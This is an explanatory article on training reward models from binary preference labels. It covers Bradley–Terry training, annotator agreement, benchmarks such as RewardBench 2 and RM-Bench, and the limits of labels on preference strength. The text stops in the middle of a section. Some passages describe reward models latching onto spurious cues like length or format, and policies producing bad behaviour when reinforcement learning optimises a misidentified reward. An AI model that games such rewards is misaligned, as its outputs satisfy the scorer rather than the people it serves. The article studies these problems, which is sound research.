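# Training reward models from binary preference labels: what the labels supply, how reasoning reward models use them, and where accuracy is lost

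## Reward models, preference pairs and the kinds of feedback people can give

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares a language model's answers. Developers use it to train the language model or to choose among its outputs, especially on tasks where no program can check the result, such as writing an engaging story. For such tasks, developers ask people to judge sample answers and train the reward model to predict those judgements.

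Most of the judgements used to train a reward model are binary labels. A person reads a preference pair, which is a prompt with two candidate answers, and the dataset records which answer they preferred, but not how strongly or why. Researchers want to know how good a reward model can become on such labels alone, and how much it improves when people also supply scores, degrees of preference or written reasons, all of which take longer to collect.

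### What reward models are for

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses of reward models. To build training data, developers generate several answers to each prompt, rank them with the reward model and keep the best. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

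Ranking and best-of-N sampling depend only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them, because a larger gap between two answers generally pushes the policy harder towards the better one. A single binary label does not directly show how large that gap should be, since it records which answer is better but not by how much.

### From prompt to stored label

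*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents unusually well how a person's judgement becomes a label. It includes 40,476 preference pairs and the guidelines the annotators were given. The prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and two different language models from a pool of 17 answered each one.

In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One answer is that Spain won on July 13th in Munich, and the other is that England won on July 14th in Berlin. Spain in fact won on July 14th in Berlin, so the Spain answer contains two mistakes and the England answer only one. The guidelines still rank the Spain answer higher because the user asked about the winner.

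Three to five annotators independently assess each such pair. Each annotator may search the web to check facts, then rates each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, and uses checkboxes to mark particular faults, such as incorrect or missing information. The annotator explains each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, then compares the two answers on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justifies the score in one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues keep the three comparison scores that agree most. They discard the pair if those scores are more than two points apart, and otherwise store the rounded average.

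A binary label keeps only the sign of that average, not the strength of the preference. Scores of -3, -3 and -2 produce the same label as three scores of -1. This can discard a lot of information. The guidelines tell annotators who consider two answers tied to slightly prefer the shorter one, so a preference based only on length can get the same label as a preference for a true answer over a false one.

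A binary label also leaves out the reasons for the preference, which vary a lot. Wang and colleagues ran a keyword search on the written justifications. Words about correctness appeared in 49% of them, words about coherence in about as many, and words about length or detail in 31%. These figures are lower bounds, because a keyword search misses reasons that are worded differently.

The HelpSteer3 annotators also do not state how sure they are, so the closest available sign of doubt is disagreement among them. If two annotators give +1 and a third gives -1, the average rounds to zero, and Wang and colleagues leave such pairs out of reward-model training. Other disagreements average to a nonzero score and become ordinary labels. Either way, the reward model is trained without any information about the annotators' doubt. The dataset's high agreement statistic (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where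 1 is perfect agreement) does not show how much doubt there was, because Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying scores and the most disputed pairs.

Finally, the label doesn't record faults in the preferred answer. The Spain answer enters the training data as the better one, even though its date and city are wrong. The label doesn't show the reward model that the answer was preferred because it said Spain, not because it said Munich.

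### Richer kinds of feedback

Other forms of feedback keep some of this information. The table below applies them to the Euro 2024 pair, with invented values.

| Kind of feedback | What the annotator supplies | What it adds to a binary label |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | The Spain answer is better | Nothing |
| Graded preference | The Spain answer is "better", as opposed to "slightly better" or "much better" | Degree, in coarse steps |
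| Ratings | Spain answer 3 out of 5, England answer 1 out of 5 | A level for each answer, which separates two good answers from two bad ones |
| Willingness to pay | 20 cents to receive the Spain answer instead of the England answer | Degree, in a unit that stays the same across prompts |
| Written critique | The Spain answer has the right winner but the wrong date and city; the England answer has the wrong winner | Reasons, and faults in the preferred answer |
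| Rubric | Winner 3 points, date 1, city 1: Spain answer 3 out of 5, England answer 2 out of 5 | Separate criteria, with weights |

Willingness to pay is a standard measure in economics, but a known weakness is that it depends on how much money people have as well as how much they care.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, scores an answer by dividing the points it earns by the points available. The score depends on the weights as well as the criteria. If the winner, date and city were each worth one point, the England answer would beat the Spain answer by two points to one, reversing the annotators' preference. The HelpSteer3 guidelines avoid this by requiring annotators to weigh the impact of mistakes rather than count them.

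Ratings and graded preferences can be turned into binary labels by checking which answer came out ahead, but a single binary label isn't enough to recover the original ratings or the degree of preference.

### Why binary labels became standard

The most obvious reason to collect binary labels is speed. A binary choice can take one click, while the full HelpSteer3 procedure takes ten ratings and three pieces of writing per pair. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training reward models with human critiques, assumes that critiques are too expensive to collect for more than a small fraction of the data and that the rest will have only labels.

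Annotators also find comparing two answers easier than scoring one, because comparing doesn't require a scale. To rate an answer 3 out of 5, a person has to decide what a 3 means and apply that meaning consistently to hundreds of answers. When comparisons do use a scale, people can use it differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor, Scale AI, mostly chose "better" in one direction or the other, while annotators from another, Translated, clustered around "slightly better" and ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently, or that Translated's prompts, which were in languages other than English, were easier. If training explains the difference, a score of 2 from one group does not mean the same as a 2 from the other. This problem affects the direction of a preference less than its strength.

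Binary labels are also convenient for developers. Malik and colleagues call the pair of a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer the canonical format, and the usual training objective, based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, requires only such pairs. The common format makes it easy to pool data. For their own reward models, Malik and colleagues combined about 270,000 pairs labeled by the language model GPT-4o with 80,000 pairs from a collection of earlier datasets.

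### Scalar and reasoning reward models

A scalar reward model outputs only a single number for each answer. Developers usually build it by adding a layer to a language model that turns the model's internal representation of the answer into a score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a scalar reward model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. The answer that correctly linked the cat to quantum superposition got 4.48. An otherwise identical answer that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. These numbers have no meaning on their own, and the output doesn't explain why the longest answer scored highest.

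A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before it judges. *EnGRICH* describes the output as a critique followed by a choice between answers A and B. For the Euro 2024 pair, it might read: "The user asked who won. Answer A names the right winner but gives the wrong date and city. Answer B gives the right date and city but names the wrong winner. Answer A is better." The last sentence is the verdict. Papers also call such models generative reward models, GenRMs or GRMs. Some score one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, which is called pointwise scoring.

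Wang and colleagues estimate that a reasoning reward model, because of its analysis, needs more than 100 times as much computation per judgement as a scalar one. This makes it hard to use in reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to judge many answers.

### Pairwise accuracy and the main benchmarks

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it agrees with the label. For a scalar reward model $R$ and a set $D$ of prompts $x$, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, Liu and colleagues write it as

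$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r)\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the chosen answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. *RightDiff* (2026) still uses the same measure. It ignores degree just as the label does: in the Schrödinger example, 4.48 against 4.47 is a full success and 4.48 against 4.66 a full failure.

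Random guessing gives 50% accuracy when each pair is judged once. But a reasoning reward model that sees both answers at once may favour whichever comes first, so *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as errors. Under this rule, a judge that flipped a coin each time would score only 25%, while a scalar model with random scores would still get 50% because the order does not affect its scores.

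Benchmarks differ mainly in where their correct labels come from. HelpSteer3, which is mostly a training set with 5% held back for validation, uses labels from trained, paid annotators. PPE-Preference uses votes from ordinary users. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built it from 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They exclude ties when calculating accuracy, so the figure covers only pairs on which the voter had a preference.

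Tan and colleagues argue, however, that on hard questions people tend to favour answers that are longer or merely sound plausible. Their benchmark, JudgeBench, doesn't use human preferences. It has 350 pairs of answers to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same language model, and one is correct while the other is subtly incorrect.

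RM-Bench tests whether reward models score answers on substance rather than style. Each of its roughly 1,300 prompts has a good and a faulty answer in each of three styles: concise, detailed and formatted. Pairing every good answer with every faulty one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the faulty answer has the more elaborate style. The best model overall in the 2024 tests scored 46.6% on these, worse than guessing. In 2025, a scalar model that Wang and colleagues trained on the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 scored 80.0%.

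Arena-Hard v2 evaluates policies rather than reward models, so it measures a reward model's effect through the policy trained with it. A language model compares the policy's answers to difficult user prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page describes the first version, in which GPT-4 judged the comparisons on a five-level scale across 500 prompts. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), that version agreed with Chatbot Arena's ranking of models 98.6% of the time. Version 2 uses the same design with newer prompts.

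RewardBench 2 needs more care because it was designed to compare more than two answers at a time, not pairs. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it picks the right one, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and earns further credit if the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the right answers.

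A reward model that can only compare two answers cannot take this test as designed, and papers have dealt with the problem differently:

- *CE-RM* (2026) reports no RewardBench 2 scores for pairwise models.
- *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares the right answer with each wrong one, in both orders, and counts a win only if the right answer beats them all.
- *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties, sets aside 500 prompts for developing its method, and asks the judge to pick the best of four on the rest.
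- *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) extracts 32 separate pairs.

The choice of procedure can change a score substantially. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would get three independent comparisons all right only 73% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true gap will differ, but RewardBench 2 scores from papers that use different procedures are not comparable.

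A reward model's high accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results in best-of-16 sampling. The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some high scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the policy. Wang and colleagues' best scalar model on RM-Bench, at 82.4%, raised a policy's score on the first version of Arena-Hard from 62.4 to 69.8, while an older reward model with only 70.7% on RM-Bench raised it to 80.7. The two training runs used different prompts, which may account for part of the difference.

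## What a scalar reward model can learn from binary labels

Most developers train scalar reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each binary label as evidence about two hidden scores, one for each answer. When the model's assumptions hold and the comparisons are numerous and varied, training can recover the differences between those scores. But real labels are noisy, most pairs have only one label, and the qualities people like often occur together, so very different scores can fit the same labels.

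### From a label to a training loss

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by giving each answer a positive strength $p$. A person choosing between answers 1 and 2 picks answer 1 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, so an answer three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns this into a statement about scores:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

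Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Training puts the reward model's own scores $R$ in place of the hidden ones and adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, that means minimising the loss

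$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)$$

If $\Delta$ is the gap $R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta R(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta R(x,y_r)\big)$$

Each training step moves against this gradient, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, 0.02 when it scores 4 higher, and 0.88 when it scores 2 lower. Pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking therefore change the model most, even if those labels are wrong.

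*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. It assumes that every answer has a fixed true score, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two scores and picks the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution and is independent from pair to pair. A normal distribution would instead give the older Thurstone model, which has a similar S-shaped curve.

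### Scores have meaning only within a prompt

The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any amount $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone changes nothing:

$$\big(R(x,y_c)+b(x)\big) - \big(R(x,y_r)+b(x)\big) = R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)$$

Scoring two answers to the same prompt 5 and 3 fits their preference label exactly as well as scoring them -10 and -12. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another, and two excellent answers can receive the same scores as two terrible ones.

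Adding the same offset to the scores of all answers to a prompt does no harm in best-of-N sampling, which compares only those answers with each other. Some reinforcement learning methods also subtract the average score of a prompt's answers, which removes the offset. The offset does matter when a developer wants a fixed threshold, such as discarding every answer that scores below zero.

### How single labels can reveal the size of a gap

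Suppose one pair has a true gap of 2 and another has a true gap of 4. With one label each, there is an 86% chance that both labels favour the better answer, in which case the two records look the same. Repeated labels would help distinguish the pairs. If 20 people judged each pair, all 20 would favour the better answer about 8% of the time for the first pair and 70% for the second.

Reward-model datasets rarely have so many labels per pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had each been compared over 26,000 times on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in one comparison, so $N$ answers yield only $N/2$ labels, but estimating $N$ unrelated scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

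A reward model gets around this by computing every score from features that many answers share. It can then learn the size of a score gap from how often the labels disagree across similar pairs, which no single pair can show. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, and Bradley–Terry training becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. For example, 1,000 prompts might each have one label and two answers that differ only in whether they give the right date. If the answer with the right date wins 881 times, the best-fitting weight for a right date is $\log(881/119)$, or about 2. If it wins 982 times, the weight is about 4.

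The estimate is accurate only if the pairs grouped together are alike. If the date was the whole question on 760 of the prompts and a side detail on the other 240, everyone might prefer the answer with the right date on the 760 and split evenly on the rest. That answer would also win about 88% of the time. A model that treats all 1,000 pairs as alike would give each a gap of 2, which is too small for the 760 and too large for the 240.

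### Why gaps can grow without limit

In the date example, the 119 dissenting labels keep the weight at 2. Raising it to 4 would lower the loss on the other 881 pairs but increase the average loss from 0.36 to 0.49. Without the dissenting labels, raising the weight would always lower the loss, because the loss on a correctly ordered pair falls from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, and never reaches zero.

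Statisticians call a dataset separable if some setting of the model ranks every pair as labelled. Doubling all the scores from that setting always lowers the loss. A large neural network can separate almost any dataset with one label per pair, because it can use incidental details to fit even mistaken labels. The size of its score gaps then depends on how long it was trained and what limited the growth of the scores, as well as on people's preferences.

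*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and adds a penalty that keeps the best-fitting gap finite. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, use a simpler penalty on the square of each score, which also stops the prompt offsets from drifting. They trained reward models on web text, treating the real continuation of a passage as the chosen answer and continuations of other passages as rejected ones. The peak gain on RewardBench 2 was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it, and the gain in best-of-N sampling was 5.4 points with it and 2.8 without. Such penalties stabilise the scores by setting their scale, but that scale need not match how strong anyone's preferences are.

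### How much information a label carries

A binary label has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit of information. It carries less when it is sometimes wrong. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one beforehand, and the label matches the true preference with probability $q$, the information in bits is

$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A label that is 90% reliable provides 0.53 bits of information about which answer is right, compared with 0.19 bits at 75% reliability and 0.03 bits at 60%. A majority vote of five independent labels that are each 75% reliable picks the right answer 90% of the time.

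Wang and colleagues collected 40,476 preference pairs for HelpSteer3. Reduced to binary labels, these pairs would hold at most 5 kilobytes of information about people's preferences, and under 1 kilobyte if the labels were 75% reliable. A reward model therefore has to get most of what it needs to judge answers, such as knowledge of language and facts, from the language model it is built on.

### How often annotators agree

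Researchers can't observe true preferences directly, so they measure how often annotators agree with each other or with themselves. This agreement rate differs from reliability, the rate at which labels match the true preference. If two annotators each match the true preference 75% of the time and err independently, they agree on only 62.5% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, 80% agreement would correspond to 89% reliability, or about half a bit of information per label. Errors that annotators share, such as favoring an answer because it is long, raise agreement without making the labels more reliable.

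Recent figures for agreement between people mostly lie between 55% and 80%:

- *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, reports agreement of around 80% in a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs. Its annotators had a rubric to follow.
- *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, found agreement of nearly 80% on 300 samples, against a reference range of 60% to 75%.
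- In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels for each sample. All three agreed on 39% of samples, two of three on 53%, and none on 8%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

People are also inconsistent when they judge the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers that did or didn't draw on personal information about them. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same comparisons again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, but the pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts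 that labels are less reliable when the two answers are closer in quality.

Published agreement also depends on when researchers measure it. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor of HelpSteer3, the agreement statistic for helpfulness ratings was 0.465 in the initial annotations. It rose to 0.706 after the contractor put every annotation through at least two human reviews.

Labels are more reliable when annotators are more sensitive or when the answers they compare vary more in quality. Sun and colleagues calculate the share of correct labels when the scores of a prompt's answers follow a bell curve. The share depends on the annotators' sensitivity multiplied by the spread of the scores, so increasing either by the same factor has the same effect. When this product is 1, 67.5% of labels are correct, and when it is 2, 78% are.

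Wide gaps are harder to estimate, however, because nearly everyone gives the same label. By the standard formula for logistic models, estimating a gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 38 labels, while a gap of 4 takes about 226. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons between answers with fairly close scores are best for recovering the differences.

### Different causes can fit the same labels

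Even perfectly reliable labels may not reveal why an answer was preferred. Suppose that in every training pair one answer is accurate and long, and the other is inaccurate and short. Let an answer's score be $w_a$ if it is accurate plus $w_l$ if it is long. The score gap in every pair is then $w_a + w_l$. If the accurate, long answer wins 88% of the time, the two weights must add up to 2, but any split between them fits the labels equally well.

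The table shows three such splits and the chance that each gives to the first answer in other kinds of pairs.

| Weights | Accurate and long vs inaccurate and short (the training data) | Accurate and short vs inaccurate and long | Both accurate, long vs short | Both long, accurate vs inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_a=2$, $w_l=0$ | 88% | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| $w_a=1$, $w_l=1$ | 88% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
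| $w_a=0$, $w_l=2$ | 88% | 12% | 88% | 50% |

Collecting more pairs of the original kind would only confirm the 88%, but adding pairs of any of the other three kinds would determine both weights. For example, pairs of an accurate, short answer and an inaccurate, long one give $w_a - w_l$, which can be combined with the known sum $w_a + w_l$. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the faulty answer has the more elaborate style, are of this type.

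In real data the qualities are correlated but still separable, and the correlation makes learning slower and less reliable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured this effect with answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates truthfulness and instruction-following separately. They generated labels from a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then trained Bradley–Terry models on the labels alone. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training pairs, accuracy was 67.8% on new pairs like those and 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. When the training correlation was 0.9, accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs fell to 57.8%, while accuracy on pairs like the training pairs barely changed. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63.

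A held-out test set drawn from the same source therefore won't expose the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) makes this point about reward learning in general. A reward model can do almost perfectly on held-out data by using irrelevant features that accompany the relevant ones, but produce bad behaviour when reinforcement learning optimizes its scores. Optimization creates new kinds of answers, in which the irrelevant features no longer accompany the relevant ones.

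*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models and their training data, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn spurious cues such as text format. A plausible explanation is that the opposing labels cancel out on substance, leaving format as the most consistent signal.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) tries to repair a reward model after it has been trained. The method estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on different parts of RM-Bench, uses these estimates to choose new weights, and retrains the model. Reweighting can increase the influence of rare pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter, but it cannot create such pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer to collect them deliberately, by varying one quality of an answer while holding the others fixed. Developers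 must first know which qualities to vary, though, and they cannot list them all.

### When score differences are recoverable

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) summarises a large body of statistical work showing that binary labels are enough for maximum likelihood to recover the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues extend this result to neural networks that compute scores from features. The learned score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true scores vary smoothly with the features and that training comes close enough to the best fit.

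The comparisons must also connect the items. If people compare A only with B and C only with D, no number of labels will show how A ranks against C. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the items as points in a network and the comparisons as links between them. Its bound on the error for any two items depends partly on how well connected the whole network is and partly on the effective resistance between the two items, a quantity from electrical circuits that is low when many short paths join two points. A dataset with one pair per prompt is a network of isolated links, so only shared features connect answers from different pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a similar result for reward models, in which the number of comparisons needed depends on connectivity and on how far apart the answers' scores are.

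Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add conditions about where the pairs come from. The features must capture everything that affects the preference, and every combination of them must have some chance of appearing. No hidden factor can influence both which pairs a person sees and which answers they prefer. Data from chatbot users can easily break the last condition, because users judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. For example, medical experts may both ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model could then wrongly predict that everyone who asks a technical question prefers a technical answer.

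The cancellation of $b(x)$ can even be an advantage, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assume that developers already have a numerical rating for every answer, which is the sum of a part that depends on the answer and a part that depends only on the prompt. The prompt's part might arise because one prompt went to a harsh rater. A pointwise loss fits each rating directly, so a model that can't represent the prompt's part makes errors that may affect its comparison of answers. A pairwise loss fits the difference between two ratings for the same prompt, so the prompt's part cancels.

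Neither loss is always better. The pairwise loss uses only differences between ratings, so it discards their absolute level, which is useful information when prompt effects are small and answers to the same prompt rarely differ in quality. In simulations, the pointwise loss led to better choices in this case, but the pairwise loss did better as prompt effects grew.

Lee and colleagues also trained simple linear scorers on a language model's answers to 800 prompts, with ratings from three existing reward models. They measured regret, the reward lost by picking the answer that the scorer ranks highest instead of the best one. Scorers trained with the pairwise loss had significantly lower regret for all three sources of ratings once each prompt had at least 64 rated answers. With 512 answers, the reduction was between 9.7% and 24%. A normal preference dataset, by contrast, has only two answers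 per prompt and no ratings. Lee and colleagues also use squared errors on numerical differences in their main theory and experiments, and leave the Bradley–Terry loss as an open question. Their results support comparing answers within a prompt, but don't show that binary labels are better than ratings.

### When annotators miss the difference

All of these guarantees assume that annotators respond to the true gap in the same way from pair to pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption. In this model, the log-odds of a choice, which the Bradley–Terry model sets equal to the score gap, are

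$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap that a careful annotator would see, $\beta$ is the attention that the difference receives, and $\eta$ is a pull towards one answer for other reasons, such as its position or a familiar format. If a fluent answer contains a serious error that takes an hour to find, $\Delta$ is large but $\beta$ is close to zero. Annotators then split almost evenly, just as they would over two equally good answers, and a Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers similar scores in both cases.

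Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators are right about every pair. In Xing's example, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. With suitable values, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because B's advantage over C is easy to notice. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit orders the answers by the sum of their win rates. A gets 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 and B gets 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, so B ranks first.

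More labels don't solve this problem, because they only measure $\ell$ more precisely. Xing proves that choice rates alone cannot separate the true gap from attention and the other influences. Even when $\eta$ is zero and $\beta$ is known, low attention increases the number of labels needed. Finding the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least about 80 labels when $\beta\Delta$ is 0.2 (a 55% majority), and about four times as many when attention is halved.

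Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. Inconsistencies around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with noise alone. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Single scores therefore don't fit the votes exactly, but the misfit is only about 0.003 bits per comparison. Uneven attention could cause it, but so could differences in prompts and voters' tastes.

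A second dataset shows more directly how people's sensitivity varies. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true gap. The effect of a given gap on people's choices varied sixfold between participants. On average, a single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Decision time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, as people took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the widest gaps. Xing suggests that annotation platforms release the decision times they already record. But judging bars is much simpler than judging long answers, where reading time could hide much of the signal.

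## Preference strength: what binary labels leave undetermined

A binary label shows which of two answers is better for one prompt. Choosing between two language models also requires knowing how much each improvement matters, because one model may be better on some prompts and worse on others. Binary labels can supply that information only if people's disagreements follow a known pattern that is the same for every prompt. Asking people how strong their preferences are is an alternative, but it has mostly brought small gains in experiments with human labels.

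### Identical labels, different best models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that learns a developer's preferences only from binary labels can always find the language model the developer would most prefer. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B makes small improvements to spelling and style on two others. The first row of the table uses their values for these improvements. The second row adds a developer who is building a writing assistant and expects almost no medical questions.

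| | Medical prompt: A better by | Spelling prompt: B better by | Style prompt: B better by | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A, by 99.6 |
| Developer 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | B, by 0.3 |

Both developers give the same three labels, so nothing in the data distinguishes them. The general proof works the same way:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts, with one model better on the first prompt and the other better on the second.
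2. Take two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second, so they prefer different models.
3. Because the developers agree on every pair, they produce identical datasets, however many pairs they label.
4. A training method that receives identical datasets picks the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

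Whitfill and Slocum assume that a developer's preferences between models are consistent enough for the value of a model $\pi$ to be a sum over prompts:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the value of that answer. The offset $b(x)$, which Bradley–Terry training cannot determine, is harmless because it adds the same amount to every model's total. But the labels don't determine how large a gap in value on one prompt is relative to a gap on another.

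Missing information about preference strength matters only when training has to accept worse answers to some prompts to get better answers to others. If some model gave the best answer to every prompt, the labels would be enough to identify it. To look for trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss ended higher than it started on 27% of the pairs. Overfitting can also raise the loss on held-out pairs, so the figure doesn't show how often trade-offs are unavoidable.

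The theorem is also a worst-case result. A language model may already have learned that medical errors matter more than typos, and a training method that uses this knowledge could often choose well. But if it chose badly, training on the labels would not correct it.

### Whether disagreement reveals strength

The usual reply is that preference strength can be estimated with the Bradley–Terry model from how often people disagree. If a larger improvement always produced more agreement, the two developers' labels would differ after enough repetitions.

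This works only if the noise in people's choices has the same scale on every prompt. Otherwise, choice rates determine only the gap divided by the noise scale, much as they cannot separate the gap from attention in Xing's model. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious typo with replacing dangerous medical advice. If the typo fix is worth 0.2 on a prompt with a noise scale of 0.04, and the medical correction is worth 100 on a prompt with a scale of 20, each beats the uncorrected answer 99.3% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would give both a gap of 5, although the medical correction is worth 500 times as much.

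Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point out that even knowing exactly how choices depend on value may not be enough to determine how much better one answer is than another. They consider people who choose each answer with a probability proportional to its value. An answer worth 1 then beats one worth 0.5 two-thirds of the time, and an answer worth 0.02 beats one worth 0.01 equally often, although the first gap is 50 times larger. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, except that the value is the strength $p$ itself instead of its logarithm.

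### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators for the most they would pay to receive the better answer instead of the worse one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 such judgements by five annotators. The answers come from Chatbot Arena and a dataset of conversations collected by Anthropic. The annotators estimated that naming an amount added 6–10% to the time they spent on each pair.

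The theorem requires values that can be added across prompts, as amounts of money can. Five \$1 improvements are worth as much as one \$5 improvement, whereas an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. In one pair with a high stated value, the prompt asked about common data structures and the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error code. In a pair with a low value, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

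To train on an amount $w$, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error:

$$L = \big(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)-w\big)^2$$

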